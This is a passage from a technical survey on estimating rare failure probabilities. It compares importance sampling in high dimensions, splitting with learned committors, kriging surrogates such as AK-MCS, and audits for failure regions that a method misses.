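| Grid committor | (5.6 ± 1.0) × 10⁻⁷ | (5.1 ± 1.0) × 10⁻⁷ |

Straight-line progress gives estimates 16 and 57 times lower than the grid committor, and its intervals exclude the right answer. The learned committor took four rounds of training and does nearly as well as the grid version. This is good evidence that the procedure can follow a winding route without being given a description of it. It is weaker evidence that the procedure can handle separate routes, because every path in this landscape has to follow the same Z shape, except for a middle stretch where two paths run side by side.

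Pigeon and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the result depends on whether the training points cover all the relevant parts of the space. This makes the procedure circular when there are several routes, because splitting supplies the training points and the network's output determines which paths splitting keeps. On a route that no training path has used, the network extrapolates. If its output there is too high, splitting will keep paths that enter the route, and the next round of training will correct the error. If its output is too low, splitting will tend to discard those paths early, leaving little data to correct the error in the next round.

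Pigeon and colleagues stop when successive networks agree on a fixed set of points taken from successful paths. In their test, a regression between the networks from the last two rounds gave a value of 0.998. But the points all lie on routes that splitting has already found, so two networks could agree just as closely while both are wrong about another route, and the stopping rule wouldn't detect the error.

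The final splitting run still gives an unbiased estimate, because its level function is fixed before it starts. But in the two-route example, a network trained only on paths with the easy start could rank the other route even lower than the original level function did. The run would then be less likely to find that route, and the rare estimates that include it would be correspondingly larger.

Adding training paths that don't depend on the current network can break this circular dependence. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* describes two techniques that Li and co-authors used to do this in 2019. Metadynamics raises the energy of places the simulation has already visited, much as the bulge method does around design points. The other technique starts the simulation at a high temperature and cools it gradually. Like magnifying the inputs, heating favours wide routes over narrow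 ones, so the training data may still miss a narrow route that matters at the true temperature.

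## Estimation in hundreds or thousands of dimensions

Magnifying the inputs and heating a simulation both spread the draws more widely to look for missed failure regions. With two inputs, a moderate spread reduces accuracy only slightly, but with 1,000 inputs, widening the proposal by 20% ruins an importance-sampling estimate. Shifting the draws to a known design point can still work well, so a large number of inputs does the most harm when the analyst doesn't know where the failures are.

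### A thin shell far from the origin

For d independent standard normal inputs, the squared distance from the origin is a sum of d squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). At d = 1,000 the squared distance is about 1,000 ± 45, and the distance is about 31.6 ± 0.7. This spread in distance stays nearly the same as d grows. Chiron (2023) tabulates the resulting ranges of distance. With 1,000 inputs, all but one draw in a million lie between 28.2 and 35.1 from the origin.

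The density is still highest at the origin, where it is exp(500) times the density at distance 31.6. But the volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r⁹⁹⁹, which outweighs the fall in density until r reaches about 31.6. A draw lands within distance 4 of the origin with probability about 10⁻⁶⁸⁶.

Suppose the system fails when α·u ≥ 4, where α is a vector of length 1. The design point is 4α, and p = Φ(−4) = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ for any number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, a typical failure has a component of 4.2 along α and 31.6 at right angles to it, so it is about 82° from the design direction. It is 31.6 from the design point, only slightly closer than a typical safe draw, which is 31.9 away. Most failures lie close to the design point when there are few inputs, but with 1,000 they are close to it only in the direction α.

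Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, used this geometry to question how much the design point matters. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* summarises their argument: most of the failure probability comes from regions of low density and large volume. They also used the geometry to explain why an ordinary random walk fails with many inputs, a problem that the component-wise walk in subset simulation avoids.

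### Shifting the draws or widening them

If the analyst centres the proposal at 4α, the weight of a draw is exp(8 − 4α·u), which the other 999 directions do not affect. The second moment of the weights is exp(16), or 8.9 million, in any number of dimensions. Most of that second moment comes from safe draws, which do not enter the estimate. Reaching a 10% error takes 450 draws whether there is one input or a thousand. The shifted draws also stay in the shell, because their average squared distance from the origin rises only from 1,000 to 1,016.

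An analyst who doesn't know α might instead widen the proposal in every direction, an example that the lecture notes *Monte Carlo methods* also use. With standard deviation σ in place of 1, each input multiplies the second moment of the weights by

σ² / √(2σ² − 1),

which is 1.05 for σ = 1.2. The factors multiply, so the second moment is about 1.05ᵈ. The table also gives the number of draws that the variance formula requires for a 10% error on the failure set α·u ≥ 4. Crude Monte Carlo needs 3.2 million in every row.

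| Inputs | Second moment of the weights | Draws for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 400,000 |
| 100 | 130 | 33 million |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Beyond about 50 inputs, widening the sampling distribution is worse than not using importance sampling. The variance formula can overstate the number of draws needed, but the sample-size law of Chatterjee and Diaconis still puts it at about 10¹⁶ for 1,000 inputs. At that dimension, the widened draws lie about 37.9 from the origin, outside the shell where the true distribution is concentrated. In a run of 10,000 draws, about four fail, and their weights are so small that the estimate is typically around 10⁻¹⁷.

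This rules out searching for unknown regions by sampling widely and correcting with weights. Gao and Karniadakis thin the tails of their heavy-tailed search component as the number of inputs grows, and they varied that number only from 2 to 20. Mixing in the true distribution keeps the weights bounded in any dimension but finds new regions no faster than crude Monte Carlo. An algorithm can start with a wide distribution and narrow it in stages, but at d = 1,000 each stage can shrink the standard deviation by only about 2% before the weights become very uneven. Starting from three times the true standard deviation would take about 50 stages, and the population could lose all its samples in a region at any of them.

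### Proposals built from samples

*Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* (Au and Beck, 2002) reports results for standard normal inputs that agree with this contrast between shifting and widening. Proposals centred at design points remain applicable if their covariance matrices stay close to the identity matrix, with variances near one and correlations near zero, but proposals built from random preliminary samples generally do not remain applicable.

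The shell may explain this. A failure found by sampling is about 31.9 from the origin, not 4. Centring a normal distribution with unit variances there gives a second moment of about exp(1,017), and its draws lie about 45 from the origin, far outside the shell. A distribution narrow enough to keep its draws in the shell would cover almost none of the failure region.

Averaging many failures works better, because their components at right angles to α tend to cancel. But the average of N independent failures still has a squared error of about d/N, which multiplies the second moment by exp(d/N). With 1,000 inputs, this factor is about 22,000 for 100 failures and 2.7 for 1,000. Fitting a covariance matrix is much harder, because it has 500,500 distinct entries. Even with 10,000 independent failures, the errors in those entries add about 30 to the divergence D, and so multiply the required number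 of draws by about 10¹³.

More samples do eventually solve the problem. *Insight from the Kullback–Leibler divergence into adaptive importance sampling schemes* (Beh, Shadmi and Simatos, 2023) finds that, for the cross-entropy method and a related scheme, the sample used to learn the proposal needs to grow only polynomially with the number of inputs, not exponentially. Katafygiotis and Zuev, however, conclude that choosing a suitable fixed proposal for a general nonlinear problem with many inputs is practically impossible. The two findings are compatible because the adaptive schemes learn their proposal from failures instead of fixing it in advance, though they need some failures to learn from.

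### When no draw fails

A proposal centred at the exact design point can still produce no failures. Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, study failures that require every input to exceed a threshold. With 20 inputs and a threshold of 1, p is 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶. The design point is (1, …, 1), at distance 4.47, and FORM gives 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ because the region beyond the tangent plane has far more probability than the corner where failures occur. After a shift to the design point, each input has an even chance of exceeding 1, so a draw fails with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. A run of 10,000 draws has a 99% chance of giving an estimate of zero.

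The shift is still asymptotically efficient for any fixed number of inputs d. As the rarity parameter γ grows, E[Z²]/p² grows only as γ^(d/2), which is slower than any exponential. With 1,000 inputs, however, the ratio grows as γ^500.

The chance that a random draw lands in a region depends mainly on the share of directions in which the region meets the shell. In high dimensions, this share can be tiny even for a region that spans a wide angle. For example, the directions within 60° of a given line from the origin make up a quarter of all directions in three dimensions, but only about 10⁻⁶⁴ of them in 1,000 dimensions.

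Searching along random directions for the distance r at which failure begins does not help much either. With 1,000 inputs, the probability that a draw lies beyond r is 99% at r = 30 and 1% at r = 33.3, so nearly every direction contributes a probability close to 1 or close to 0, and the search amounts to counting failures. If a region has probability 10⁻⁶ and meets the shell between these radii in one millionth of the directions, 10,000 random directions have a 99% chance of missing it. The estimate then omits the region, and an analyst who has already found another region cannot tell from the total that this one is missing.

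A gradient search can find such a region with much less computation, because a gradient shows how g changes in all 1,000 directions at once. For the failure set α·u ≥ 4 with g = 4 − α·u, the standard search reaches the design point in one step from any start. *Is it time to adjust the sails?* proposes finding the lowest g on a sphere around the origin, with many restarts, and then repeating the search on larger or smaller spheres. Breitung accepts that this takes longer than subset simulation, and it can still miss a region that no restart leads to. Some simulators can calculate the whole gradient quickly, but as Chiron notes, estimating it by changing one input at a time takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs.

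### What a design point is still good for

A design point gives a useful direction in which to shift the draws, even when the shape of the boundary near it is a poor guide to the failure probability. Suppose the system fails when v ≥ 4 + κ|w|²/2, where v is the component along the design direction and w contains the other 999 components. In the shell, where the failures are, |w|² is close to 999, so a curvature of κ = 0.002 moves the boundary outward by about 1. At |w| = 4, the same curvature moves it by only 0.016. The design point is (4, 0, …, 0) in every row of the table.

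| κ | FORM | SORM | True probability | Draws for a 10% error after shifting to the design point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,200 |
| 0 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 450 |
| −0.002 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.75 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 540 |

FORM's estimate is about 100 times too high in the first row and 40 times too low in the last. SORM's estimates are within a factor of two of the correct values, but computing them requires all 999 curvatures. The shifted proposal can be constructed from the design point alone, and about a thousand draws from it are enough to show that FORM is wrong.

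The direction can be useless if the boundary is strongly nonlinear. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* considers a system that fails everywhere outside a sphere, with p = 10⁻⁶. All points on the boundary are equally close to the origin, so there is no unique design point, and FORM underestimates p. With 1,000 inputs the sphere has a radius of about 35, and FORM returns about 10⁻²⁶⁸. Shifting the draws to one of the boundary points still gives an estimate that is far too low, typically around 10⁻²¹² with 10,000 draws. Subset simulation would work well here if g falls steadily with distance from the origin.

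Valdebenito, Pradlwarter and Schuëller (2010), in *The role of the design point for calculating failure probabilities*, compared methods on structures with different numbers of inputs and degrees of nonlinearity. They concluded that approximations such as FORM may not suit nonlinear problems with many inputs. They preferred advanced simulation methods for these problems, but warned that even simulation may not be applicable in some extreme cases. Alibrandi, Alani and Koh (2015), however, in *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis*, thought FORM may work well in many engineering problems with a large number of inputs, but pointed out that it gives no indication of its accuracy.

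Engineers also use the design point to describe how a system fails. Broccardo and Royset argue in *Beyond the Design Point* that it describes the most likely way to reach the failure boundary, not the expected state once failure has occurred. They add a *mean failure point*, which represents failures of average severity. For a flat boundary at distance 4, this point lies in the same direction as the design point, at distance 4.23. With 1,000 inputs, any individual failure is likely to be far from both points.

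### Learning only a few directions

Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, reduce the number of quantities that the cross-entropy method has to learn. Each component of their normal mixture has the covariance matrix

C = s²I + WWᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and W has one row per input but only eight columns. The component can stretch in up to eight directions and has the same variance s² in all the others. With 200 inputs, this takes about 1,600 numbers per component, compared with 20,100 for a full covariance matrix. In their tests, each round kept 2,000 draws and fitted eight components to them, or about 250 draws per component.

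The experiments used three kinds of system. The first fails beyond any of four planes at distance 3.5. The second is a vibrating mass that fails if its displacement after two seconds is too large in either direction. The third is a simulated F-16 in a dive, with drifting roll and pitch sensors, which fails if it hits the ground or stalls. The true failure probabilities range from 6 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. The table gives the average error over 50 trials, and also the spread for the low-rank mixture.

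| System | Inputs | Low-rank mixture | Full-covariance mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four planes | 40 | −2.4% ± 1.8% | −99.7% |
| Four planes | 60 | +0.1% ± 2.7% | −99.9% |
| Vibrating mass | 100 | −1.2% ± 2.4% | −99.9% |
| Vibrating mass | 200 | +0.4% ± 3.1% | −99.9% |
| F-16 | 202 | −49% ± 62% | −99.9% |

Most of the 2.4% error for four planes with 40 inputs comes from the crude Monte Carlo reference, which is 9.55 × 10⁻⁴, while the exact probability is 9.30 × 10⁻⁴. In each of the first four rows, a low-rank estimate took 30,000 draws. Crude Monte Carlo would have had an error of about 19% with the same number of draws.

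On the F-16, crude Monte Carlo would have done better than the low-rank method, which used 69,000 draws on average. Simple counting with that many draws would have found about 42 failures and had an error of 15%. The low-rank method did find both ways of failing, whereas the full-covariance mixtures produced only stalls. Yet a full-covariance mixture whose estimate was 99.8% too low had the best score, 0.89, on a measure of how well the draws cover the true failures. The measure is based on whether each true failure has a generated draw nearby, which is probably uninformative with 202 inputs because most draws are about equally far apart.

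The method assumes that failures vary in only a few important directions. Kruse and colleagues justify this by saying that a system typically has far fewer ways of failing than inputs. The four-plane system satisfies the assumption by construction, because only two directions affect failure however many inputs there are. The assumption is less certain to hold for a system such as the MNIST classifier, which has at least 100 dominating points.

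## Replacing the simulator with a learned surrogate

The low-rank method took 30,000 runs per estimate, or more than three years of computing at an hour per run. Analysts with slow simulators therefore often fit a *surrogate*, a fast statistical model of g, to a few dozen or a few hundred runs and count failures on the surrogate instead. *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (2026) reports that this can greatly reduce the computation needed to estimate the probability of a rare event if the surrogate is accurate and doesn't take too much computation to build. However, a surrogate's own error estimate can be wrong in places where nobody has run the simulator.

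### Predictions with a standard deviation

*Gaussian-process regression*, which engineers call kriging, treats g as a random function. Before any runs, g(x) is normal with mean m and standard deviation s at every x. The correlation between its values at two points falls with the distance between them, for example as

R(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/(2ℓ²)).

The length scale ℓ determines how quickly g can vary. After runs at x₁, …, x_n with results y, the prediction at x is again normal, with

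μ(x) = m + r(x)ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − m) and σ²(x) = s² (1 − r(x)ᵀ R⁻¹ r(x)).

The matrix R holds the correlations among the runs, and r(x) holds those between x and the runs. At a point where the analyst has run the simulator, μ equals the result and σ is zero. Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011) estimate m, s and ℓ from the same runs by maximum likelihood. The results y affect σ only through s and ℓ, and σ otherwise depends only on where the runs are.

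### The AK-MCS algorithm

Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011), in *AK-MCS*, combined kriging with crude Monte Carlo in what became a standard method:

1. Draw a large pool of candidates from the input distribution, without running the simulator on them.
2. Run the simulator on a small initial set of points, often about a dozen.
3. Fit the surrogate, compute μ and σ for every candidate, and estimate p as the share of candidates with μ ≤ 0.
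4. Give each candidate the score U = |μ|/σ.
5. If the smallest U is below 2, run the simulator on that candidate and return to step 3.
6. Otherwise, compute the relative error of crude Monte Carlo for a pool of this size. If it is too large, add candidates and return to step 3. If not, stop.

A small U means the candidate is near the predicted failure boundary, σ is large, or both. The predicted sign is wrong with probability Φ(−U), because g(x) would have to be at least U standard deviations from μ in the direction of zero. *CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis* (2023) gives this probability as 2.3% at U = 2. The figure is correct only if g behaves like a random function with the fitted m, s and ℓ.

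Even then, a 2.3% chance of misclassifying each candidate can be too high. With p = 10⁻⁵, a pool of a million contains about ten failures. If 1,000 safe candidates had U = 2, the surrogate would misclassify about 23 of them on average. Some later stopping rules therefore add up the misclassification probabilities, Φ(−U), over the whole pool and compare the total with the number of predicted failures.

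*Active learning for structural reliability* (2021), a survey and benchmark, describes these methods as combinations of interchangeable parts, including the surrogate, the rule for choosing runs and the algorithm that estimates p. The usual test is the four-branch system, which has p = 2.22 × 10⁻³ and takes crude Monte Carlo about 45,000 runs to estimate with a 10% error. Gerasimov and Vořechovský collect published results for this system in *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition*. AK-MCS obtained 2.233 × 10⁻³ from 96 runs, and several methods published between 2018 and 2022 needed 24 to 43.

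Gerasimov and Vořechovský consider the test easy because p is so high. The failure boundary is also a single closed curve around the safe set, so a surrogate that refines the boundary can follow it from one branch to the next. It could not reach a separate failure region this way.

### Regions outside the pool

AK-MCS runs the simulator only on points in its candidate pool. If the pool has N points drawn from the true distribution, the chance that none of them falls in a region of probability q is exp(−Nq). Let p be the failure probability. With N = 100/p, which gives a sampling error of about 10%, the chance of missing a region that holds a tenth of p is exp(−10), or about one in 22,000. A large enough pool is therefore likely to miss only regions that contribute little to p.

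When p is very small, such a pool becomes too large to evaluate even with a surrogate. Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, studied a 56-bar truss with p = 4.9 × 10⁻⁸. Keeping the sampling error to 2% would have taken about 50 billion candidates, so Yeh instead drew a million from a normal distribution centred at the truss's design point. This works if there is only one important failure region. In the two-region example, a million candidates drawn around (0, 5) have only about a 4% chance of including one with u₁ above 4 and u₂ below 2, so the pool almost always misses the neighbourhood of (4, 0).

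### A dip between the runs

A region can also go unnoticed when the pool contains many candidates from it. Take one standard normal input and let g = 3.5 − u, except for a dip around u = −3 that makes the system fail between −3.1 and −2.9. The dip does not affect g at −4 or −2. The probabilities are:

| Region | Probability | Expected candidates in a pool of a million |
|---|---|---|
| u > 3.5 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 233 |
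| The dip | 8.98 × 10⁻⁴ | 898 |
| Either | 1.13 × 10⁻³ | 1,131 |

Suppose the analyst starts with runs at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, whose results all lie on the straight line. With ℓ = 2, the maximum-likelihood values are m = 3.5 and s = 2.55, and the predictions at u = −3 and u = 3 are:

| | u = −3 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| μ | 6.79 | 0.21 |
| σ | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| U | 22 | 0.7 |
| Probability of a wrong sign | Below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 24% |

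The two points are equally far from the nearest runs, so σ is the same at both. But μ is large at −3, so U is high there and the algorithm runs the simulator only on candidates above u = 2. After a few of these runs, every candidate has U of at least 2. The analyst reports a failure probability of about 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, roughly a fifth of p, although the pool contains about 900 failures in the dip. The algorithm would have made the same choices for a system without the dip, because both systems give the same output at every point it ran.

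Refitting the length scale would not help. The five results lie on a straight line, so maximum likelihood would give a much larger ℓ, which would make σ at −3 even smaller.

Breitung's kinked g can cause a similar error. A surrogate fitted to runs with u₁ below 3.5 might extend the slow decline of g past the kink and predict μ = 0.45 at (4, 0), where g is zero. If σ there is below 0.22, U exceeds 2 and the algorithm can stop without finding the dominant region.

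### Stopping without all the regions

Yeh measured how often surrogates miss failure regions, using two versions of the four-branch system and a system that fails beyond any of four planes, with 20 or 100 inputs. The failure probabilities were between 2.2 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³. Yeh counted a region as learned if the surrogate estimated the region's probability to within a factor of two.

Each run stopped when the sum of Φ(−U) over the pool was at most 2% of the number of predicted failures in two consecutive rounds, or when it reached its budget of 100 simulator calls plus 10 per input. Like the rule that every U must be at least 2, the 2% rule relies entirely on the surrogate's own μ and σ.

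| | Met the stopping rule | Ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|
| All regions learned | 470 | 992 |
| At least one region not learned | 17 | 181 |

All 198 estimates in the bottom row were too low. This partly reflects the grouping, because every unlearned region had an estimated probability below half its true value. The other regions could have been overestimated enough to offset this, but they were not. The 17 estimates that met the stopping rule were between 11% and 62% too low.

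The stopping rule is still informative. About 3.5% of the runs that met it left a failure region unlearned, compared with 15% of those that ran out of budget. But the systems were much simpler than a real structure, and Yeh knew all their failure regions in advance, so 3.5% is not a general error rate.

How the algorithm searches for its next simulator run also matters. When points were chosen one at a time, a gradient search with many restarts left at least one region unlearned in 59 of 60 runs on the systems with up to 20 inputs. AK-MCS, which picks from the pool, left a region unsampled in 5 of 60. The pool has candidates in every region in proportion to the region's probability, whereas the gradient search plausibly converged on the dominant design point from most of its starts.

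Yeh found a related problem in a 23-bar truss that appears to have only one design point. A search that isn't limited to a pool of candidate inputs needs a score that favours probable inputs. Otherwise it can follow the predicted boundary into regions of negligible probability. Yeh used Φ(−U) times the input density as the score. The table gives the median estimate after 200 simulator calls, divided by the reference value of 1.52 × 10⁻³.

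| How the algorithm chose the next run | Share of checks in which it found the best known score | Estimate divided by reference |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 96% | 0.31 |
| Swarm search finished by gradient steps | 88% | 0.73 |
| Gradient search with restarts | 84% | 0.92 |
| Smallest U in the pool | Does not use this score | 1.01 |

Searches that maximised the score more reliably gave worse estimates. The three searches placed their runs at median distances of 0.37 to 0.78 from the design point, compared with 3.48 for AK-MCS. Their surrogates were therefore accurate near the design point but labelled much of the rest of the failure region safe. Yeh noticed the pattern only after seeing these results. Follow-up analyses supported it, with exceptions in other problems.

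### A failure region enclosed by safe points

Gerasimov and Vořechovský's own method uses only whether each run failed, so it does not assume that g is smooth. It divides the space between the runs into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and labels a whole triangle safe if all its corners are safe. It then chooses each new run either to split a triangle with both safe and failed corners or to extend the explored area outwards. It is unaffected by the misleading slopes of g in Breitung's two-region example, and it finds both regions.

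It has a different weakness, which Gerasimov and Vořechovský demonstrate with a test designed to make it fail. They placed a circular failure region where the input density is high. The first runs landed around the circle, and the method enclosed it in triangles with only safe corners. The method never places a new run to check an all-safe triangle, so later runs refined or extended the triangulation elsewhere. Triangles cannot enclose a failure region that extends to infinity, and outward exploration should eventually reach it.

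Gerasimov and Vořechovský's remedy is to reserve some runs for areas that the method has labelled safe. They tested this on a system with 24 closed failure regions inside the safe area and another failure region beyond it. They placed every tenth run where it would best fill a gap, regardless of the labels. The method needed about 2,500 runs, including 250 reserved ones, to hit the 16 most central closed regions. They admit that the strategy was not yet entirely successful.

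This test was also easy for a rare-event problem, with p = 0.073. Crude Monte Carlo with 2,500 runs would have found about 184 failures and had an error of 7%. If the analyst chooses the extra runs at random from the candidates labelled safe, the method needs essentially as many runs as crude Monte Carlo. In the one-dimensional example, each such run has a probability of 0.0009 of landing in the dip, so about 3,300 runs are needed for a 95% chance of finding it. Filling gaps is much faster in that example because −3 lies in the middle of a gap, but the number of gaps grows rapidly with the number of inputs.

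### Correcting the surrogate with real runs

*Metamodel-based importance sampling* uses the surrogate to choose where to sample and then corrects its errors with the real simulator. Let π(x) = Φ(−μ(x)/σ(x)) be the surrogate's probability that x fails. Dubourg and colleagues draw inputs from the proposal

h(x) = π(x) f(x) / p_s, with p_s = ∫ π(x) f(x) dx.

The weight of a draw is f/h = p_s/π, so the failure probability splits into two factors:

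p = p_s × α, with α = E_h( 1_F(X) / π(X) ).

The first factor requires only the surrogate, which runs quickly, so the analyst can estimate it from millions of draws. To estimate the second, the *correction factor* α, the analyst draws a few hundred inputs from h with a Markov chain and runs the simulator on each. This factor is 1 if the surrogate classifies every point correctly and without uncertainty, and below 1 if the surrogate overstates the failure probability.

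Dubourg and colleagues applied the method to a plate with eight holes, using 20 inputs to describe its uncertain stiffness. They stopped training the surrogate at 1,000 runs, an arbitrary choice because they had no better criterion, and used 250 more runs for the correction.

| Method | Simulator runs | Estimate of p | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation (reference) | 25,000 | 1.70 × 10⁻⁵ | 15% |
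| Bulge method with FORM | 1,168 | 0.65 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
| Metamodel-based importance sampling | 1,250 | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 10% |

The last estimate is consistent with the reference, given the errors of both. However, Dubourg and colleagues also report p_s = 2.85 × 10⁻⁵ and α = 0.412, whose product is 1.17 × 10⁻⁵, not the 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ in their table. They describe the surrogate as rather accurate, although a correction of 0.412 means it overestimated p by a factor of more than two.

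The correction works well when the surrogate is uncertain or overestimates the probability of failure, because the draws then reach the places where it is wrong, but it works badly when the surrogate gives almost no probability to a real failure region. In the one-dimensional example, π is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ at the centre of the dip, so in practice all the draws from h will come from around 3.5 and beyond. The true correction factor is 4.9, but the estimate will be close to 1, and its error bar will not reflect the missed region because it is computed from the same draws. An estimated correction factor near 1 can therefore mean either that the surrogate is accurate or that it has missed a region entirely.

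The more real runs the correction uses, the more likely it is to find a failure region the surrogate missed. Suppose the missed region is as probable as all the failures the surrogate predicts. A draw from h then lands in it with probability about π, so 250 draws have a 95% chance of finding it only if π is at least 1.2%, which means U is at most about 2.3. If AK-MCS has already brought every U to at least 2, the correction adds little protection against a region of this size. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) also uses a Gaussian process to guide importance sampling, and keeps adding simulator runs until the budget runs out.

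### What guaranteed exploration would require

Recent methods try to balance refining the known boundary against exploring elsewhere. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) treats these as two competing objectives, and defines exploration as reducing the surrogate's uncertainty over the whole input space. With s and ℓ fixed, σ depends only on where the runs are, so running the simulator where σ is largest fills gaps. This would probably have exposed the dip at −3, but it could still miss a failure region narrower than the remaining gaps.

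A guarantee requires an assumption about g that does not come from the surrogate. For example, suppose the analyst knows that g cannot change by more than L per unit of distance. A run that returns g(x) > 0 then proves that every point within g(x)/L of x is safe. For g = 3.5 − u with L = 10, 22 well-placed runs would prove that there is no failure between −4 and 3.4. If g dipped below zero in that range, no set of runs could complete the proof, and the analyst would know to search the part that remained unproven.

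This quickly becomes impractical with more inputs. Suppose there are six inputs and g depends only on the first, in the same way as before, but the analyst does not know this. Each run within distance 4 of the origin certifies a ball of radius at most 0.75, so covering that part of the space takes at least (4/0.75)⁶, or about 23,000, runs. With 20 inputs, it takes more than 10¹⁴. The analyst must also know L, and estimating it from the runs does not solve the problem, because runs that miss a dip also miss its steep sides.

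Yeh recommends choosing runs from a pool by default and adding a check that uses information from outside the surrogate. If the analyst knows the separate ways of failing, the check can be an estimate of the probability of each. Otherwise, Yeh suggests checking how well the runs cover the input space or testing the surrogate on independent samples, but has not validated either check.

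## Checking for missed failure regions and reporting a bound

Yeh's advice to add a check from outside the surrogate applies to every method that steers its runs towards failure. A reviewer who has to accept or reject an estimate can begin by splitting the failure probability in two:

p = p_found + p_missed.

The failure probability is the sum of p_found, the probability of failures that the method's draws can realistically reach, and p_missed, the probability of all other failures. The error bar and the weight diagnostics describe only p_found. Other checks can reveal a missed region, but few of them can put an upper bound on p_missed when they find nothing.

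| Check | Can reveal a missed region | Limits p_missed if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Error bar, weight diagnostics | Rarely | No |
| Crude Monte Carlo audit | If the region is probable enough | Yes, to about 3/N |
| Repeats from new starts | If some starts lead there | No |
| A second method | If it has different weaknesses | No |
| Search by optimisation | If g leads there | No |
| List of known failure modes | If the mode is on the list | No |
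| Certified bound | Yes | Yes, if its assumptions hold |

### Auditing with crude Monte Carlo

The simplest audit is to draw N fresh inputs from the true distribution and count failures. If the failure probability is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, which is a 95% upper bound on p when no input fails. If one input fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, and if three fail, to about 7.8/N.

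In the two-region example, suppose the analyst has sampled only around (0, 5) and reports 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. The reviewer makes 100,000 crude runs. If the report were right, the chance of seeing any failure would be only 3%, so a single failure is strong evidence against it. The true probability is 3.20 × 10⁻⁵, which makes the chance 96%. The other 4% of audits see no failures and give a bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, slightly below the true value.

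The reviewer can also use the audit to bound p_missed separately. This requires a rule for which failures belong to the found part, fixed before the audit so that nobody can stretch the found region to include an inconvenient failure. Suppose the analyst sampled around (4, 0) instead, and the rule assigns failures with u₁ ≥ 4 to the found part. With 10,000 draws, the upper limit on p_found is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. If no audit run fails outside that half-plane, the upper limit on p_missed is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. Each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. The reviewer can then report that p is at most 7.0 × 10⁻⁵, about twice its true value.

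The audit takes far fewer runs than estimating p by crude Monte Carlo, but the number still grows as 1/p. Showing that the missed part is no larger than an estimate of 10⁻⁶ takes three million failure-free runs, or nearly six years at a minute each. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ takes three billion runs. A missed region with a probability of 10⁻⁷ would make that second estimate a hundred times too low, but an audit of 100,000 runs would have only a 1% chance of finding it.

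It therefore helps to know what limit the decision requires. If p must be below 10⁻⁴, then 30,000 failure-free runs are enough to show this at 95% confidence, and the reviewer doesn't need to trust the steered estimate. If p must be below 10⁻⁸, no feasible audit can show that the requirement is met, and acceptance has to depend on assumptions about the system.

### Repeating the calculation and comparing methods

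Repeated runs should differ in more than their random numbers. The analyst can change the starting points, the number of draws per level, the level function or the algebraic form of g, since each can determine which region a method misses. The reviewer should compare both the estimates and the locations of the failures across runs.

A second method is a more useful check if it fails for different reasons than the first. In the two-region example, subset simulation with 500 draws per level misses the dominant region in 77% of runs, and the two-component cross-entropy method, which also ranks its draws by g, loses it in about 95%. If an analyst runs each once, there is a 73% chance that both miss the region and agree on an answer about a hundred times too low. A gradient search from a random start goes to the wrong design point only 7.5% of the time, so the chance that it and subset simulation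 both miss the region is about 6%.

A second method's agreement is evidence that no failure region is missing only to the extent that the method would have disagreed if one were. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that an estimate omits an important region. Agreement lowers that chance to 2.4% if the second method would expose the omission 90% of the time, but only to 19% if it would do so 5% of the time. When methods share a blind spot, their agreement provides no evidence about regions in it, however many methods agree.

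*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. The first has two inputs and two dominating points, with probabilities as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the points and gave estimates about 50% too low, usually with a reported relative error below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A reviewer who saw only these two results would think they agreed fairly well.

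In the second example, an automated car follows a human-driven one for 60 seconds, and the 15 inputs are the lead driver's random actions, one every four seconds. Crude Monte Carlo produced no crashes in 10,000 runs, so there was no reference value. Single-normal cross-entropy and splitting again gave stable estimates, but a 64-component cross-entropy mixture and a variant of Arief and colleagues' method both gave higher ones. Arief and colleagues concluded that the two lower estimates were wrong. This is reasonable because missing a region usually makes an estimate too low, but it is not conclusive because single runs can also come out too high, as some subset simulation runs did in the two-region example.

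### Searching for failures deliberately

The reviewer can also ask someone to search for failures that the report omits, initially without estimating their probability. In standard normal space, a useful search looks for the failure closest to the origin outside the regions already found, for example with the bulge method. If the search finds a new failure, the analyst adds a component to the proposal there and estimates the region's probability, which may be negligible if the region is far from the origin.

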